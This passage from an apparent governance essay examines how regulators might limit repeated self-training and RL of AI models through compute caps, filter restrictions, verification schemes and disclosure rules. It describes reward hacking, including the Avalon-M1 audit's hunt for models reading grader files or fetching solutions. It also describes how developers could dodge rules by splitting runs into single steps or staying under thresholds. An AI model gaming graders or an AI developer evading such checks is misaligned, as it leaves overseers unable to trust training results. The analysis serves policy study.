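The rule would also affect large companies. *Scale or Reason?* describes distillation as the standard way to train the smaller members of a model family, citing DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral. The theorem provers, robot controllers and web agents discussed earlier also learned from filtered model-written data. A ban would push developers back toward human-written examples, which are expensive and, for some of these tasks, hardly exist.

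The usual remedy is to exempt small projects. Scher and colleagues would leave training runs below $10^{22}$ operations without oversight, which would protect most university research but also repeated self-training. A 12-round RAFT run of the size described earlier takes about $2.4\times10^{18}$ operations including generation, so some 4,000 of them together would fit under the exemption. A few rounds of self-training can fall below the threshold even when a large developer runs them.

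### Restricting the filter or the task

A regulator could limit what the filter may reward instead of the number of rounds. Cohen and colleagues worry most about agents that plan far ahead, so a rule might allow filtered answers to single questions but forbid rewarding a model for a sequence of actions. This would still allow most mathematics and chat training. An inspector could often recognise a violation in the training file, because an agent's run contains commands and their results.

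A developer could hide the sequence by cutting each successful run into single steps and saving every step as a separate prompt and response. Each pair would look like an answer to one question, although the filter had rewarded the whole run. The regulator would then have to inspect the filter and the raw runs.

The restriction would also block some safety training. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) fine-tunes agents on their own multi-step runs to teach them to follow an organisation's rules in areas such as travel and banking. A program called a gate checks each change the agent tries to make. In 71 training runs the agent completed its task but, according to the gate, broke a rule. In 26 of those the gate had refused a legitimate change. The paper recommends replaying the starting model's runs through the gate before training to find such errors. A legal limit on filters would face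 the same difficulty, because what a filter rewards can differ from its description.

*Avalon-M1* (2026) illustrates how much work checking takes. Its developers trained a model with RL in 147 environments, simulated settings where it attempted tasks and earned rewards. Every one to three days they audited 10,000 to 100,000 sessions, searching the logs for attempts to read the grader's files or fetch solutions from code-hosting sites. When many sessions had exactly the same score, they suspected that a constant answer was enough to earn it. They also reconstructed the finished work from the three best sessions in each environment and checked what it did. An outside auditor would need the same logs, and probably about as much labour, to know what a developer's filter had selected for.

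Another option is to cap only the rounds that use the rewards easiest to exploit, allowing many rounds with a reliable answer checker but few with a reward model. Guo and colleagues voluntarily did something similar when they used a learned model of human preferences only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's second RL stage, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. But even a few rounds may be unsafe, since iterative DPO with badly corrupted labels did most of its damage in the first round.

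Any such rule would need different records for different filters. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) criticises the single label "RL-based tuning" for hiding this. When people rate the responses, an auditor can examine who they were and how consistently they judged. When an AI model rates them against written principles, the auditor has to examine the principles and that model's biases instead.

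### What verification proposals offer

Existing proposals for verifying AI agreements could help document a loop of training rounds that a developer declares, but they would help less in detecting a small loop that it hides. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that any model in large-scale use should have a declared training history, which a verifier would check by repeating random parts of it. To show where its data came from, the developer could point to the text's position in a large public dataset, have a third party confirm that it supplied the data or, for synthetic data, hand over the program that generated it. With that program and the right checkpoint, a verifier could regenerate a sample and compare it with the declared data. A dishonest supplier could still vouch for false data.

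The paper's focus on very large amounts of computing is a more serious obstacle. Its example of a rule within scope covers 90% of a leading model's training data. A rule covering all of the data might be out of scope, because a developer could break it with little computing power. Filtered responses from a few rounds usually make up far less than a tenth of a model's total training data.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimated that data centres could start keeping registries of training transcripts in under a year, and that methods for partly repeating the training were one to five years away. They focused on pretraining but expected that agreements might later have to cover post-training. One of their more practical ideas is to group chips into pods of, for example, 128, with slow connections between pods. The pods could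 serve text to users but could not be combined for a large training run. Repeated rounds of fixed-dataset training would probably still be possible under this restriction, because the pods could generate the text and a single pod could fine-tune a fairly large model.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, came closer to a rule on RL. He proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of a model's weights, which inspectors would match to the developer's training transcript. He said this could reveal, among other properties, the fraction of training steps that used RL. He also gave an example of a combined rule, under which a model that had received more than a set amount of RL for writing code could not exceed a set score on certain tests. If inspectors classified each step by its loss, the three-round run with 16 samples per prompt would have an RL fraction of zero.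 The limit on test scores would be harder to avoid, but only if it applied regardless of how the model was trained.

Better logs would not solve this problem either. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) describes a hash-chained record of an RL run in which a verifier can replay every recorded action in the environment. Like the training ledger described earlier, the record can't prove that the claimed training procedure produced it. An early version of the format also included a label that had no effect on training, so two otherwise identical runs got different hashes. Regulators who wanted to compare rounds across companies would have to standardise such details.

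### Draft agreements, laws and disclosure rules

The leading draft agreements limit arithmetic operations rather than rounds of training. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes, as its main provision, a ban on developing AI systems above an agreed amount of computation. Scher and colleagues add a separate limit of $10^{23}$ operations for post-training, which also applies to further training of models that existed before the agreement. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) keeps that limit and the others.

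The draft by Scher and colleagues treats RL and repeated rounds alike. Its definition of a training run names fine-tuning, RL and "iterative self-play", so a developer would gain nothing by relabelling one as another. But the definition covers processes that optimise a model's weights, with no mention of generating the data beforehand. It also leaves unclear whether successive runs on the same model are counted together. These gaps matter for filtered SFT because generation can take most of the computation and each round can be a separate run.

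Two other provisions could restrict the loop more directly. Above $10^{22}$ operations, developers could use only techniques on an approved list, and the draft counts data generation among the methods used to create leading models. The body keeping the list could leave out repeated self-training. Developers would also have to hand over all training data before such a run began. Read literally, this rule requires whole-run commitment, which on-policy RL could not meet. A developer could still report each round as a new run, unless inspectors refused to approve it.

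Enacted rules have also mostly used computation as their measure. Scher and Thiergart cite the European Union's AI Act and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, as examples of rules with compute thresholds. Neither counts rounds or caps RL. The AI Act's recitals do address one of the gaps in the draft agreement by including synthetic data generation in the computation used for training.

The AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template for this summary, published in 2025, has a section on synthetic data, where providers state whether they trained the model on AI-generated data and which models generated it. A provider that named its own earlier model would reveal at least one generation of self-written data. The template does not require providers to state how many generations there were, how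 many responses they discarded, or what the filter selected for.
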